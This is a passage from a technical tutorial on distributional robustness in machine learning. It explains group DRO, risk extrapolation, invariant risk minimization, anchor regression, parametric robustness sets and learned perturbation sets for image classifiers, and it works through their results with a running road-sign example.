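At standard settings, group DRO made almost no difference on two of the datasets. The networks fitted nearly every training example in every group, so even the worst group's training loss was close to zero and maximizing over groups had little effect. Early stopping prevented this, and training then had to favour some groups over others. Compared with ordinary training at standard settings, early-stopped group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 26, 47 and 12 points and lowered average accuracy by 4.1, 3.0 and 1.1 points. That is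 worthwhile for anyone who expects the rare groups to become common. But Sagawa and colleagues tested on the same groups they had protected in training, so the gains apply to a shift that someone has already described correctly.

### Extrapolating beyond the mixtures

The next region may have more shade than any region the company has visited. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, assume that future shifts will go in the same directions as the observed ones, but further. They keep the weighted sum of risks $R_e$ over environments and allow negative weights down to a limit $\lambda_{\min}$:

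$$\max_{\lambda}\ \sum_{e=1}^m \lambda_e R_e(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_e\lambda_e=1,\ \ \lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}$$

Suppose the risk is 0.2 in the open region and 0.4 in the wooded one, and the minimum weight is −1. The worst case puts a weight of 2 on the wooded region and −1 on the open one, so the objective guards against a risk of $2\times0.4-1\times0.2=0.6$. In the example, this is the risk in a region where $2\times30\%-10\%=50\%$ of pictures are shaded, which is possible. If the classifier did worse in the open region instead, the weights would swap and describe a region where $2\times10\%-30\%=-10\%$ of pictures are shaded, which is impossible. Krueger and colleagues accept such negative probabilities as a by-product of the method.

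Extrapolation can select a classifier that does worse in every known environment. Suppose a second classifier has a risk of 0.45 in both regions. Group DRO selects the first classifier because its worst known risk, 0.4, is below 0.45. The extrapolated objective selects the second because 0.45 is below the first classifier's extrapolated risk of 0.6. The second classifier is the right choice for a region with 50% shade, but not if future regions resemble the known ones.

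V-REx is a simpler version that penalizes the variance of the risks:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{e=1}^m R_e(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\big)$$

The first classifier's risks add up to 0.6 and have a variance of 0.01, while the second's add up to 0.9 and have no variance, so the second has the lower V-REx objective when $\beta$ exceeds 30. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx more stable and effective than the min-max version.

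They tested both on Colored MNIST, where the task is to classify red and green digits as low or high. Green digits are high 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. Any mixture of the training environments stays between 80% and 90%, and group DRO reached a test accuracy of only 22.3%, against 17.1% for ordinary training. Extrapolating to 10% takes a weight of 8 on the 80% environment and −7 on the 90% environment. V-REx reached 68.7%, where the best possible result is 75%.

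However, some of these results came from tuning on the test environment, which is impossible when the target is unknown. Krueger and colleagues also ran V-REx in DomainBed, a set of benchmarks, choosing its settings with data from the training environments only. It scored 52.1% on coloured digits, compared with 52.0% for ordinary training, and the two methods were within a point of each other on the three other image datasets. V-REx also did badly on simulated data where label noise varied between environments. If half the labels in one region are illegible, a classifier can only have equal risks across regions by doing badly everywhere.

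### How many environments invariance needs

A more ambitious method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), is designed to avoid specifying the size of the shift (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, *Invariant Risk Minimization*, 2019). It looks for features of the input for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. The shape of a sign should pass this test, because it has the same relation to the sign's meaning in every region, while the foliage behind the sign should fail. A classifier that uses only stable features should then work in regions absent from the training data.

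Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, calculated how many environments this requires, assuming unlimited data from each. In their model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, and $d_e$ others have one that varies between environments. When the input is a linear function of these features, IRM recovers the stable ones only if the number of environments exceeds $d_e$. With fewer environments, some solution passes IRM's test, relies on unstable features, and has a lower risk than the correct solution, so training selects it.

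For example, suppose pictures of stop signs in one region contain on average 1 unit more foliage and 3 units more sky than pictures of yield signs. In another region, the differences are 3 and 1. Neither feature is stable, but their sum differs by 4 units in both regions, so IRM will treat the sum as stable if the noise is also the same. In a third region, where stop signs have less foliage and less sky than yield signs, a classifier that relies on this sum will be systematically wrong. To avoid this, the company would have needed training data from the third region. Photographs have far more than two unstable features, and Rosenfeld and colleagues think real datasets are unlikely to contain enough environments.

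Rosenfeld and colleagues found that when the input is a non-linear function of the features, adding training environments helps only if they roughly cover the possible target environments. They constructed a classifier that matches the ideal one on all but a tiny share of the training data, but behaves like an ordinary classifier in any environment far enough from the training ones. If the unstable features reverse their relation to the label, this classifier's accuracy can fall almost to zero. They extended these results to alternatives that penalize the variance of the risks, such as V-REx.

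A theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues requires the number of environments to grow in proportion to the number of parameters in the representation, but they called this pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) later gave cases in which two environments contain all the necessary information and a practical form of IRM still fails, because its test differs from true invariance. In the DomainBed comparison by Krueger and colleagues, IRM also did about as well as ordinary training. A company with pictures from five regions therefore shouldn't expect IRM to identify the stable features.

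### Scaling the observed shifts

Anchor regression needs fewer environments because it gives a weaker guarantee. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method for linear prediction of a number $Y$ from inputs $X$. The method assumes a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes plus noise. Each such function is called a mechanism. The anchor $A$ is a variable, such as the region or the experimental batch, that affects the other variables but is not affected by them.

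Let $r=Y-X^\top b$ be the prediction error and $\bar r_A$ the part of it that $A$ can predict. Anchor regression minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\bar r_A)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\bar r_A^2\big]$$

Setting $\gamma=1$ gives ordinary least-squares regression, and a larger $\gamma$ puts more weight on errors that differ systematically between environments. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this objective equals the largest expected squared error over a set of shifts. The anchor's effect on the training data determines the directions of these shifts, and $\gamma$ determines how large they can be. If the anchor moves the data along a single direction, the set contains shifts of up to $\sqrt\gamma$ times the typical size observed.

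In one of their examples, a hidden variable $H$ affects both $X$ and $Y$, as when an unobserved gene regulates two observed ones. The anchor is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability:

$$X=A+H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y$$

$H$ and the two noise terms have variance 1. The true effect of $X$ on $Y$ is 1, but ordinary regression gives 1.67, because a high $X$ is also a sign of a high $H$. At test time, a fixed shift $t$ replaces $A$. The expected squared errors follow from the equations:

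| Predictor | Coefficient | $t=0$ | $t=1.8$ | $t=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression ($\gamma=1$) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 10.33 |
| Anchor regression ($\gamma=5$) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 5.33 |
| True causal effect ($\gamma\to\infty$) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal coefficient is best only for shifts above about 3.5. Rothenhäusler and colleagues conclude that a purely causal predictor is often too conservative, because real shifts are rarely arbitrarily large.

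The example also contains a Y|X-shift, although only the mechanism for $X$ has changed. After a shift of $t$, the expected value of $Y$ at a given $X=x$ is $2x-t$, so the same input now needs a different prediction. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a paper on tracing anomalies to their causes, makes the general point that if $X$ and $Y$ share an unobserved cause, a change in the mechanism for $X$ alone can change $P(Y\mid X)$. A set of X-shifts would leave this change out. A set defined by changes to the mechanism for $X$ includes it without allowing every other change in the labels.

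### Shifting a chosen mechanism

Parametric robustness sets let the modeller choose the direction of the shift and do not require a linear model. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) uses the example of a model that predicts whether a patient is ill from inputs that include whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test and what the result was. Doctors order tests more often for sick patients, so an order is evidence of disease. A new testing policy would change how strongly an order indicates disease.

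Let $Y$ be 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one, and let $O=1$ mean that a doctor ordered the test. In their simulation,

$$P_\delta(O=1\mid Y)=\sigma\big(-1+2Y+\delta_0+\delta_1Y\big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts log-odds into a probability. Without a shift, doctors test 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. The parameter $\delta_0$ changes testing for everybody, and $\delta_1$ adds a change for sick patients only. All other mechanisms stay the same, including the one that links disease to test results.

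With no limit on $\delta$, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. Thams and colleagues get the same unrealistic hospital from an existing method that takes the worst 20% of cases within each patient group, and they avoid it by bounding $\delta$. If only $\delta_0$ varies, between −2 and 2, the testing rate stays between 5% and 73% for healthy patients and between 27% and 95% for sick ones. A doctor can judge whether these rates are plausible but can't do the same for a Wasserstein radius.

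Finding the worst $\delta$ exactly is hard in general, so Thams and colleagues approximate the expected loss near the source distribution with a quadratic function:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[L]\approx\mathbb{E}[L]+\delta^\top g+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta$$

Source data alone are enough to estimate the vector $g$ and the matrix $G$. For $\delta_0$, the entry of $g$ is the average covariance between the loss and whether a test is ordered, among patients with the same disease status. If the model does worse on tested patients than on similar untested ones, this entry is positive and more testing raises the expected loss. Known algorithms can then maximize the quadratic function over all $\delta$ up to a given length. In the simulation, this method found the true worst case for $\delta_0$ between −2 and 2, where reducing testing hurt performance more than increasing it.

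In their larger experiment, Thams and colleagues tested a model that predicted gender from images of artificial faces. The image generator took attributes such as age, baldness and lipstick as inputs. They let 31 parameters of the attribute distribution vary, limiting the shift to a total length of 2. The worst shift they found lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. In a typical case, the changes included drops in baldness from 62.2% to 45.5% among older men and from 37.8% to 21.4% among young men, and a rise from 4.7% to 10.9% among older women. None of 400 random shifts of the same length lowered accuracy as much. The quadratic approximation predicted an accuracy of 86.3%, close to the actual 87.4%. A search that directly reweighted the source examples found a milder shift, with an actual accuracy of 88.9%, and overestimated its effect, predicting 82.1%.

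This method evaluates a fixed model and does not train one. If the hospital finds that its model depends too much on testing policy, it still has to choose a remedy. It could drop the test and predict from age alone, which would protect its predictions from any change in testing policy, but Thams and colleagues consider that too conservative when policies change only moderately. Every shifted distribution is a reweighting of the source, so the set, like an f-divergence ball, cannot include a distribution with snowy pictures if the source has none.

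### Directions that nobody has observed

Suppose the company predicts the distance to a sign from its brightness and its width in the picture, and its two regions differ only in brightness. A new lens then makes every sign look wider. Anchor regression offers no guarantee against this shift at any $\gamma$, because the anchor did not affect width in the training data. Group DRO and V-REx don't help either, because both regions have the same distribution of widths, and any weighting of the two, even with negative weights, keeps that distribution.

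Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study this situation for linear models. The training data fix the true effect of $X$ on $Y$ only along directions in which the environments differed. Along other directions, several values of the effect fit the data equally well, and each implies a different worst-case risk. Earlier analyses mostly treated such cases as failures. Kostin and colleagues instead minimize the largest of these worst-case risks:

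$$\min_{b}\ \sup_{\theta\ \text{fits the data}}\ \ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}(\theta)}\ \mathbb{E}_Q\big[(Y-X^\top b)^2\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the unknown true effect and noise structure. Suppose that, given the data, the effect of width could be anything from 0 to 2. A shift of size $t$ in width adds about $t^2(\beta-b)^2$ to the error, where $\beta$ is the true effect and $b$ is the coefficient in use. The added error can reach about $4t^2$ if $b=2$, but only about $t^2$ if $b=1$. If the shift may be large, the company should choose a coefficient near the middle of the range, even though its data give no evidence that the true effect lies there.

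Kostin and colleagues prove that existing robust methods are suboptimal in such cases. On gene-expression data, these methods fell further behind the best achievable error as more of the test data came from unseen environments, and allowing for the unknown directions gave better predictions. This is the best answer so far to the objection that past environments don't reveal the directions of future shifts. But the proof covers only linear models, the set excludes changes to the mechanism for $Y$ and to hidden variables, and the modeller must still supply an upper bound on the shift in every direction.

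Labelled target data can resolve some of the uncertainty that remains after using the source data. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) considers linear causal models in which the shift adds a term to certain variables. When the shift is large, some candidate predictors keep the same risk while the risk of the others becomes large, so target data can quickly rule out the high-risk ones. If the modeller knows the causal graph (which variables affect which) and which variables shifted, there may be only one stable candidate. Otherwise many candidates may remain, and the guarantee is weaker.

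### Missing groups and unmeasured variables

Group DRO depends on choosing the right groups. Suppose the classifier misclassifies every picture from an old camera and no others, and that camera took 10% of the pictures in both regions. The error rate is then 10% in every mixture of the regions, so group DRO can't detect the problem. If the company uses the old camera for everything next year, the error rate will be 100%. Sagawa and colleagues accept that groups must come from prior knowledge, but argue that the alternative, a general ball around the training data, leads to training against implausible distributions. Duan and colleagues add that a modeller without natural groups can divide the data by time period, but this only helps if the relevant cause changed between periods.

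Unmeasured variables cause more trouble for causal methods, which depend on knowing what affects what. In another example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the shift changes the hidden variable $H$ instead of $X$. Predicting with the true causal effect is then less accurate than ordinary regression for every size of shift. Anchor regression can cover such a shift if the anchor also changed $H$ in the training data. Thams and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs data on the relevant variables. It can change how often faces have beards but can't easily change how a face with given attributes looks. They warn that a low worst-case loss over the wrong set of shifts creates false confidence.

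The correct training objective also depends on the causal graph. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for data from several sources, describes two cases in which an unmeasured variable links the source, such as the hospital, to the disease. If the disease causes the features, as with symptoms, then among patients with the same diagnosis, predictions should not depend on the hospital. If the features cause the disease, predictions should not depend on the hospital at all. Suppose 10% of patients at one hospital and 30% at another have a disease that causes their symptoms. A modeller who assumes the opposite causal direction will train the model to predict the same rate at both hospitals, so it cannot classify every patient correctly.

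Multiple environments can at least reveal that a variable is missing. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) uses the fact that a change in a hidden common cause makes several observed mechanisms change in the same environments. Its algorithm searches for such joint changes and did much better than competing methods in experiments. A modeller who finds a joint change knows to look for another variable, but still has to identify and measure it.

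Duan and colleagues raise a broader doubt about methods that search for stable features. They point out that common benchmarks contain such features by design, while business data often combine X-shifts with Y|X-shifts. For example, the retailer's email discounts had no stable relation to whether customers left.

### Who chooses the bound

Each of these methods requires the modeller to choose one number ($\lambda_{\min}$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ or the length of $\delta$). The choice matters a great deal. In the experiment with artificial faces, the worst shift of length 2 lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, while the worst shift of length 8 lowered it by 23. Group DRO has no such number, but only because it excludes everything except mixtures of the observed groups.

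Duan and colleagues recommend holding out each environment in turn, training on the rest, and choosing the setting that works best on average. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) also uses cross-validation to choose its robustness parameter, which was 30 in one simulated example. This is better than guessing, but it measures only how much past environments differed from one another. If the company has regions with 10%, 20% and 30% shade, predicting the third from the first two requires a minimum weight of −1. If its next region has 70% shade, extrapolating from the regions with 10% and 30% requires −2, which the company could not have learned by holding out any of its existing regions.

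Inputs from the target are more informative, even without labels. Kostin and colleagues note that the modeller can use them to calculate the bound on the shift directly. Before retraining its classifier, the sign company could send someone to the new region for a day to take pictures. The pictures would show how much darker the signs are there, but not whether any of them mean something else.

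## The set as realistic transformations of each input

A modeller can use pictures from a new region to build a function that turns a sunny picture of a sign into a snowy picture of the same sign, with a few numbers controlling the snow. If those numbers vary within limits, the function's outputs form a perturbation set. Such a set can include heavy snow, a very large change in pixel distance, and still leave out the much smaller change that turns a 3 into an 8. Unlike reweighting, it also supplies new pictures.

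Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, call such a function a model of natural variation and write it $G(x,\delta)$. Here $\delta$ stands for the controlling numbers and $\Delta$ for their permitted range. Training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, G(x,\delta), y)\Big]$$

Setting $G(x,\delta)=x+\delta$ gives ordinary adversarial training, in which $\delta$ has one entry for every pixel value. For photographs with 150,528 pixel values, Robey and colleagues used a $\delta$ of only eight numbers. This makes the search much easier, but it can find only changes that $G$ can produce.

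### Transformations written by hand

For some changes, $G$ is a short formula. The dimming set from the first section needs one number, and so does a rotation. Robey and colleagues vary the background of handwritten digits by replacing every pixel value of 12 or less (out of 255) with a chosen colour, which takes three numbers to specify.

Weather and camera faults need longer programs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best-known collection, ImageNet-C, made by editing ImageNet pictures. It has three kinds of noise, four of blur (defocus, glass, motion and zoom), three of weather (snow, frost and fog) and five digital changes (brightness, contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each of these fifteen types comes at five levels of severity, for 75 corruptions in total.

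Training against this set would be simple, since the inner maximization could compute all 75 losses and take the largest. But Hendrycks and Dietterich designed it for testing, and measure performance on common corruptions instead of the worst case. They found that image classifiers from AlexNet to the later ResNet had hardly become more robust relative to their accuracy on clean pictures.

The severity levels are program settings, and level 3 snow doesn't correspond to a known rate of snowfall. The sign company therefore couldn't use weather records to work out which levels will appear in its cameras' images. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on systems that satisfy a stated metric but miss its purpose, quotes another objection, that ImageNet-C assumes a model has no prior knowledge of a corruption even if it has already processed many images with that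 corruption. A camera on a foggy road takes many foggy pictures in a row, and a model could adapt to them, so a low ImageNet-C score may underestimate how well the model would perform there.

### Learning the transformation from unpaired pictures

When nobody can write a program for the transformation $G$, Robey and colleagues learn it from two collections of unlabelled pictures, such as signs in sun and signs in snow. The same sign doesn't have to appear in both. If $P_A$ is the distribution of sunny pictures and $P_B$ is the distribution of snowy ones, then $G(x,\delta)$ should have the distribution $P_B$ when $x$ is drawn from $P_A$ and $\delta$ is random.

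They mostly use an existing image-translation network called MUNIT, which works as follows:

1. For each collection, an encoder splits a picture into a content code (what the picture shows) and a style code (the conditions). A decoder rebuilds the picture from the two codes, and training penalizes any difference from the original.
2. To translate a sunny picture, the network keeps its content code, draws a random style code, and gives both to the decoder for snow. Training adds a penalty if encoding the result does not return the same two codes.
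3. A further network learns to tell translated pictures from real ones, and the decoder learns to produce pictures that this network accepts as real.

After training, the random style code serves as $\delta$.

Matching the two distributions is only safe if both collections show the same signs in the same proportions. Suppose that 10% of the sunny pictures and 30% of the snowy ones show an ice warning, because road authorities put up more of them where it snows. A function whose outputs matched the snowy collection exactly would have to turn other signs into ice warnings in at least 20% of the sunny pictures. The classifier would then train on these pictures with their old labels. The penalty on the content code discourages such changes, but it also makes the match worse. Robey and colleagues assume that both collections come from a common dataset or distribution. To meet this assumption,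 the sign company would probably have to photograph the same roads again in winter.

The range $\Delta$ is another weak point. MUNIT trains with style codes from a standard normal distribution, but Robey and colleagues limit each entry of $\delta$ to between −1 and 1 when they train the classifier. About 95% of MUNIT's eight-number codes have at least one entry outside that range, so the perturbation set may leave out much of what the generator learned to produce. Robey and colleagues call the choice of range "not fundamental" and leave other choices to future work.

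### Three training algorithms

Robey and colleagues propose three ways to approximate the min-max problem. All three train on both the original and the altered images, and a parameter $k$ controls how much computation they use.

- Model-based robust training (MRT) tries $k$ random draws of $\delta$ and trains on the draw with the highest loss.
- Model-based adversarial training (MAT) runs $k$ steps of PGD on $\delta$, starting from $\delta=0$. It requires a differentiable $G$.
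- Model-based data augmentation (MDA) draws $k$ random values of $\delta$ and trains on all the resulting pictures, without looking for the worst.

MRT is only weakly adversarial. Its pseudocode draws a random $\delta$ for every picture in a batch, repeats this several times, and keeps the set of draws with the highest total loss. High and low losses largely cancel out within a batch, so the average loss varies little from one set to another. With 64 pictures, ten sets and roughly normal losses, keeping the worst set raises the average loss by only about 0.19 standard deviations. Choosing the worst of ten draws separately for each picture would raise it by about 1.54.

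Robey and colleagues found that random sampling (MRT) generally worked better than gradient search (MAT), even though MAT searches hardest for the worst case. This is the opposite of the usual result for norm balls. On a shift from dark to bright photographs of house numbers, MAT's accuracy was 81.9% with one gradient step and 75.6% with five, while MRT's was 81.2% with one draw and 82.6% with ten. MAT did better on some shifts, such as one to brighter photographs of German road signs, where it reached 64.8% and MRT reached 50.4%.

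### What the generators had already seen

The ImageNet-C experiment used 60 object classes. For each corruption, Robey and colleagues trained a generator on clean and corrupted pictures of 10 classes, then trained a classifier on clean pictures of the other 50 and tested it on corrupted pictures of those 50. The generator's training data therefore included the exact corruption used in the test, but on different objects. They compared MDA with ordinary training and with AugMix, which mixes standard edits of each picture and uses no examples of the test corruption.

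| Corruption | Ordinary training | AugMix | MDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 20.9% | 1.1% | 31.1% |
| Contrast | 41.1% | 0.7% | 50.0% |
| Brightness | 26.9% | 0.6% | 53.0% |
| Fog | 8.7% | 29.1% | 24.6% |
| Frost | 16.3% | 29.5% | 36.0% |

MDA improved on ordinary training by 9 to 26 points, but the comparison with AugMix is much less reliable. Guessing among fifty classes gives 2%, so AugMix's scores on the first three rows probably reflect a fault in training or testing. Wong and Kolter also got worse results on CIFAR10 with the public AugMix code than the published ones. On fog, where AugMix clearly worked, it beat MDA without having seen the corruption.

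Other experiments gave the generator less information about the test pictures. The experiment in the last row of the next table used MDA, and the others used MRT.

| Test pictures | What the generator had seen | Ordinary training | Model-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| German road signs, high contrast | Unlabelled high-contrast pictures from the same dataset | 44.5% | 68.4% |
| Dark pictures from another road-sign dataset | The same change in brightness on German signs | 47.6% | 73.0% |
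| Road signs in the heaviest snow | Lighter snow | 60.9% | 70.7% |
| Road signs in the heaviest haze | Lighter haze | 47.5% | 70.1% |
| House numbers, bright and low-contrast | Each change separately | 13.6% | 49.9% |

The snow and haze rows are the most encouraging for the sign company, which might have pictures of light snow but not of a blizzard. Ordinary training even had an advantage in those rows, because it could use labelled pictures of the lighter snow and haze, while MRT had only unlabelled ones. In the setting of the second row, the company could borrow a generator someone else had trained on foreign signs.

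In this table, only the tests on German road signs and house numbers involve natural shifts. For these, Robey and colleagues sorted unmodified photographs by a simple measurement, such as calling a picture high-contrast if its lightest and darkest pixel values differed by more than 230. The snow and haze were synthetic, and these tests don't show whether robustness to synthetic shifts carries over to natural ones. More importantly, every generator was trained on the kind of change that appeared in the test. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a learned transformation can extend a known shift to new objects or greater severity, but not that it can predict an unknown one.

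The results also depend on the quality of the generator. For a shift from low-contrast to high-contrast house numbers, Robey and colleagues saved copies of one generator at points between 10 and 4,000 training steps and trained classifiers with each copy. After 10 steps, the generator produced only noise, and the classifier scored about the same as the 55.9% from ordinary training. Accuracy rose as the generator improved, and MRT reached 74.3% in the main experiment on this shift.

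The bad generator did no harm, perhaps because the classifier also trained on the original pictures. But noise is a mild failure, and this experiment did not test a generator that turns a 3 into a clear 8, which would teach the classifier a wrong answer. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that a learned generator is not guaranteed to reflect natural conditions accurately.

### Learning the set from pairs

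Wong and Kolter learn the set from pairs, each consisting of a picture $x$ and an altered version $\tilde x$ of the same picture or scene. A pair shows directly what changed, so the generator does not have to separate content from conditions by itself. They use a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which has three parts:

- An encoder receives both pictures and outputs a normal distribution over codes $z$ that describe the change.
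- A prior network receives only $x$ and outputs its own normal distribution over codes, with mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$.
- A decoder $g$ receives a code and $x$ and produces an altered picture.

Training rewards the decoder for reproducing $\tilde x$ and penalizes the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior's. The classifier has no $\tilde x$ to work from, so its perturbation set uses the prior:

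$$\mathcal{S}(x)=\big\{\,g(\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\,u,\ x)\ :\ \|u\|_2\le\epsilon\,\big\}$$

This set is a norm ball in the space of codes, and the decoder maps the ball to a set of pictures. Adversarial training can then run PGD on $u$ instead of on the pixels.

Wong and Kolter set the radius $\epsilon$ from data. They encode held-out pairs, measure how far each code lies from the prior's mean in units of $\sigma(x)$, and use the largest distance. This is easier to defend than a guessed radius, but a single unusual pair can determine $\epsilon$. In their experiment on image corruptions, $\epsilon$ was 28, while half of the codes lay within 3.9 and three quarters within 10.2.

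They judge a learned set by the two tests from the first section. The set must contain something close to $\tilde x$, which they call the "necessary subset" property, and $\tilde x$ must be likely under the set's distribution, which they call the "sufficient likelihood" property. Two theorems connect these properties to CVAE training. Let $e$ bound the decoder's average squared error when the code comes from the encoder. Let $r$ be the radius of a ball that contains a share $1-\alpha$ of a standard normal distribution, and let $K_i$ bound the disagreement between the encoder and the prior in the $i$th entry of the code.

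The first theorem proves that some code in a ball of radius

$$\epsilon=Br+\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i K_i}$$

produces a picture whose squared error is at most $e/(1-\alpha)$. The constant $B$ depends on the $K_i$ and approaches 1 as they shrink. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, for instance, the set contains a picture with at most twice the error $e$. So a CVAE that reproduces the altered pictures well also gives a set that covers them.

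The second theorem shows that random codes from the prior, restricted to radius $r$, have an average squared error of at most $He/(1-\alpha)$, where $H$ grows exponentially with the $K_i$ and also depends on $r$. In the corruption experiment, the codes had about 500 entries and the KL divergence was 69. These values make $H$ so large that the theorem gives no useful limit on the error, though it still gives a reason to reduce the training loss.

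The measured errors are more informative. They are mean squared errors per pixel on test pairs.

| Data | Error of the closest picture found in the set | Average error of random pictures from the set |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated, rescaled and moved digits | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Corrupted CIFAR10 pictures | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| Scenes under different lighting | 0.006 | 0.049 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.005 means a typical pixel is off by about 0.07. That is close for an average over twelve kinds of corruption, but the set could still reproduce one of them badly.

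### Results on corruptions and lighting

Wong and Kolter's corruption experiment used CIFAR10 versions of the twelve non-noise ImageNet-C corruptions, all at the highest severity. They fitted the generator to training pictures with all twelve corruptions, then tested classifiers on new pictures with the same corruptions and with three others (Gaussian blur, spatter and changed colour saturation). The last column gives accuracy on the worst picture PGD finds in the learned set within radius 10.2.

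| Training | Clean pictures | The twelve corruptions | Three further corruptions | Worst case in the learned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 10.1% |
| On the corrupted pictures themselves | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 17.8% |
| On random pictures from the learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 43.4% |
| Adversarial, on the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 55.6% |

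The learned set clearly helped, even compared with training on the real corrupted pictures, and it barely hurt performance on clean ones. Most of this benefit did not need a worst-case search, since random sampling and adversarial training differed by at most 0.3 points on clean and corrupted pictures. Adversarial training had a clear advantage only in the last column, which shows results on the test it had trained for.

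The three further corruptions were also fairly similar to the original twelve. For example, one of the three was Gaussian blur, and the set already covered defocus blur. An existing classifier trained against an $\ell_2$ ball of pixel changes, without any corrupted pictures, reached 82.8% on these three.

The lighting experiment used real photographs, so it bears more directly on natural shifts. The dataset contains about a thousand scenes, each under 25 kinds of lighting, and the task is to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. The generator had seen the same kinds of lighting on other scenes. Training under one fixed light gave 37.2% accuracy across test lighting, compared with 41.7% for adversarial training on the learned set and 45.2% for training on the real photographs under all the lights. In the worst case within the learned set, adversarial training did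 better than training on the real photographs, with 35.4% accuracy against 27.1%.

A company that has collected pairs should therefore first try adding them to its training data. A learned set is more useful if the company is concerned about rare, extreme lighting, or if it wants to apply the changes found in one collection of pictures to another.

Wong and Kolter also used randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. It can certify, with high probability, that no change within a given radius alters the answer. For corruptions, their most robust version certified 39.4% of pictures at radius 3.9 and none at 10.2. Its accuracy on the three further corruptions was 65.0%, slightly lower than with ordinary training.

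### Coverage without tightness

The necessary subset property measures coverage only. A set containing every possible picture passes with an error of zero, because it contains $\tilde x$ itself. For a learned set, raising $\epsilon$ can only reduce the error of the closest picture. A low error is therefore a good sign only if there is also some evidence that the set does not contain much else.

Wong and Kolter also report the distance from a real altered picture to the farthest picture in the set. For corruptions it was 0.17, compared with 0.005 for the closest picture. This distance does not measure tightness, since a set that rightly contains both fog and snow must include pictures far from any particular foggy one. They argue that for adversarial attacks, a set that is too large is usually better than one that is too small. That is reasonable when testing a defence, where a small set would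 hide weaknesses, but in training a large set can include pictures that no longer match their labels. At the full radius in the lighting experiment, the worst pictures had dark shadows that began to obscure the objects. Checking whether people can still recognize the objects would suggest a smaller radius.

CVAE training does not prevent such pictures, as Wong and Kolter show with a simple function. Suppose the decoder's error, as a function of a single code $z$, is zero except for a triangular spike at $z=0$, with height $a$ and a base of width $2/a^2$. The area under the spike is $1/a$, so as $a$ grows, the average error approaches zero while the maximum grows without limit. Training on average error would therefore do little to remove the spike.

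The sufficient likelihood property has the same weakness, because it also depends on averages. Suppose 99% of the codes give realistic snowy signs and 1% give signs that no one could read. The unreadable signs would barely change the result of a test based on random codes. But if they have the highest loss, an exact inner maximization will choose them for every training picture, while random sampling will produce them in about one of every hundred draws. This may partly explain why random sampling did so well in Robey and colleagues' experiments. The less a modeller trusts the generator, the stronger the case for sampling from the set instead of searching for its worst member.

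The radius may also not match what a user would call severity. Wong and Kolter trained the generator for their corruption model only on the most severe examples. A ball of radius 5 contained all the examples of defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but left out snow, frost and fog. A company that reduced the radius to get milder weather could therefore exclude the weather corruptions while still including blur.

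### Pairs, combined shifts and changed labels

Pairs are easy to make with an editing program but hard to collect for many natural shifts. The sign company can photograph a sign at noon and again at dusk, but it may have to wait six months for a matching picture in snow. By then the trees will have lost their leaves, and someone may have replaced the sign. The generator will learn these changes along with the snow, and if the new sign is a different type, it will learn to change the label.

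It also helps to know which picture in a pair is unaltered. Wong and Kolter tested this on CIFAR10 by comparing pairs that always started from the clean picture to pairs of two corrupted pictures. The error of the encoder's own estimate of the closest picture was 0.005 for the first kind and 0.019 for the second, although a more careful search reduced the difference to 0.001. The company may not need many versions of each sign, since one altered version per digit gave about the same coverage as an unlimited supply in tests on transformed digits.

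Combined shifts need either examples of the combination or a way to build it. Robey and colleagues apply one learned transformation after another:

$$G(x,\delta)=G_1\big(G_2(x,\delta),\delta\big)$$

This worked well for bright, low-contrast house numbers, as the earlier table shows. For ImageNet pictures with both changed contrast and fog, it raised accuracy from 8.4% to 23.2%. But both transformations receive the same $\delta$, so their strengths cannot vary independently. If a certain $\delta$ produces heavy fog in one and a slight change of contrast in the other, the set cannot combine that fog with a large change of contrast. Separate parameters would fix this, but they would make the search larger and the set looser, and fifteen corruptions already give 105 pairs.

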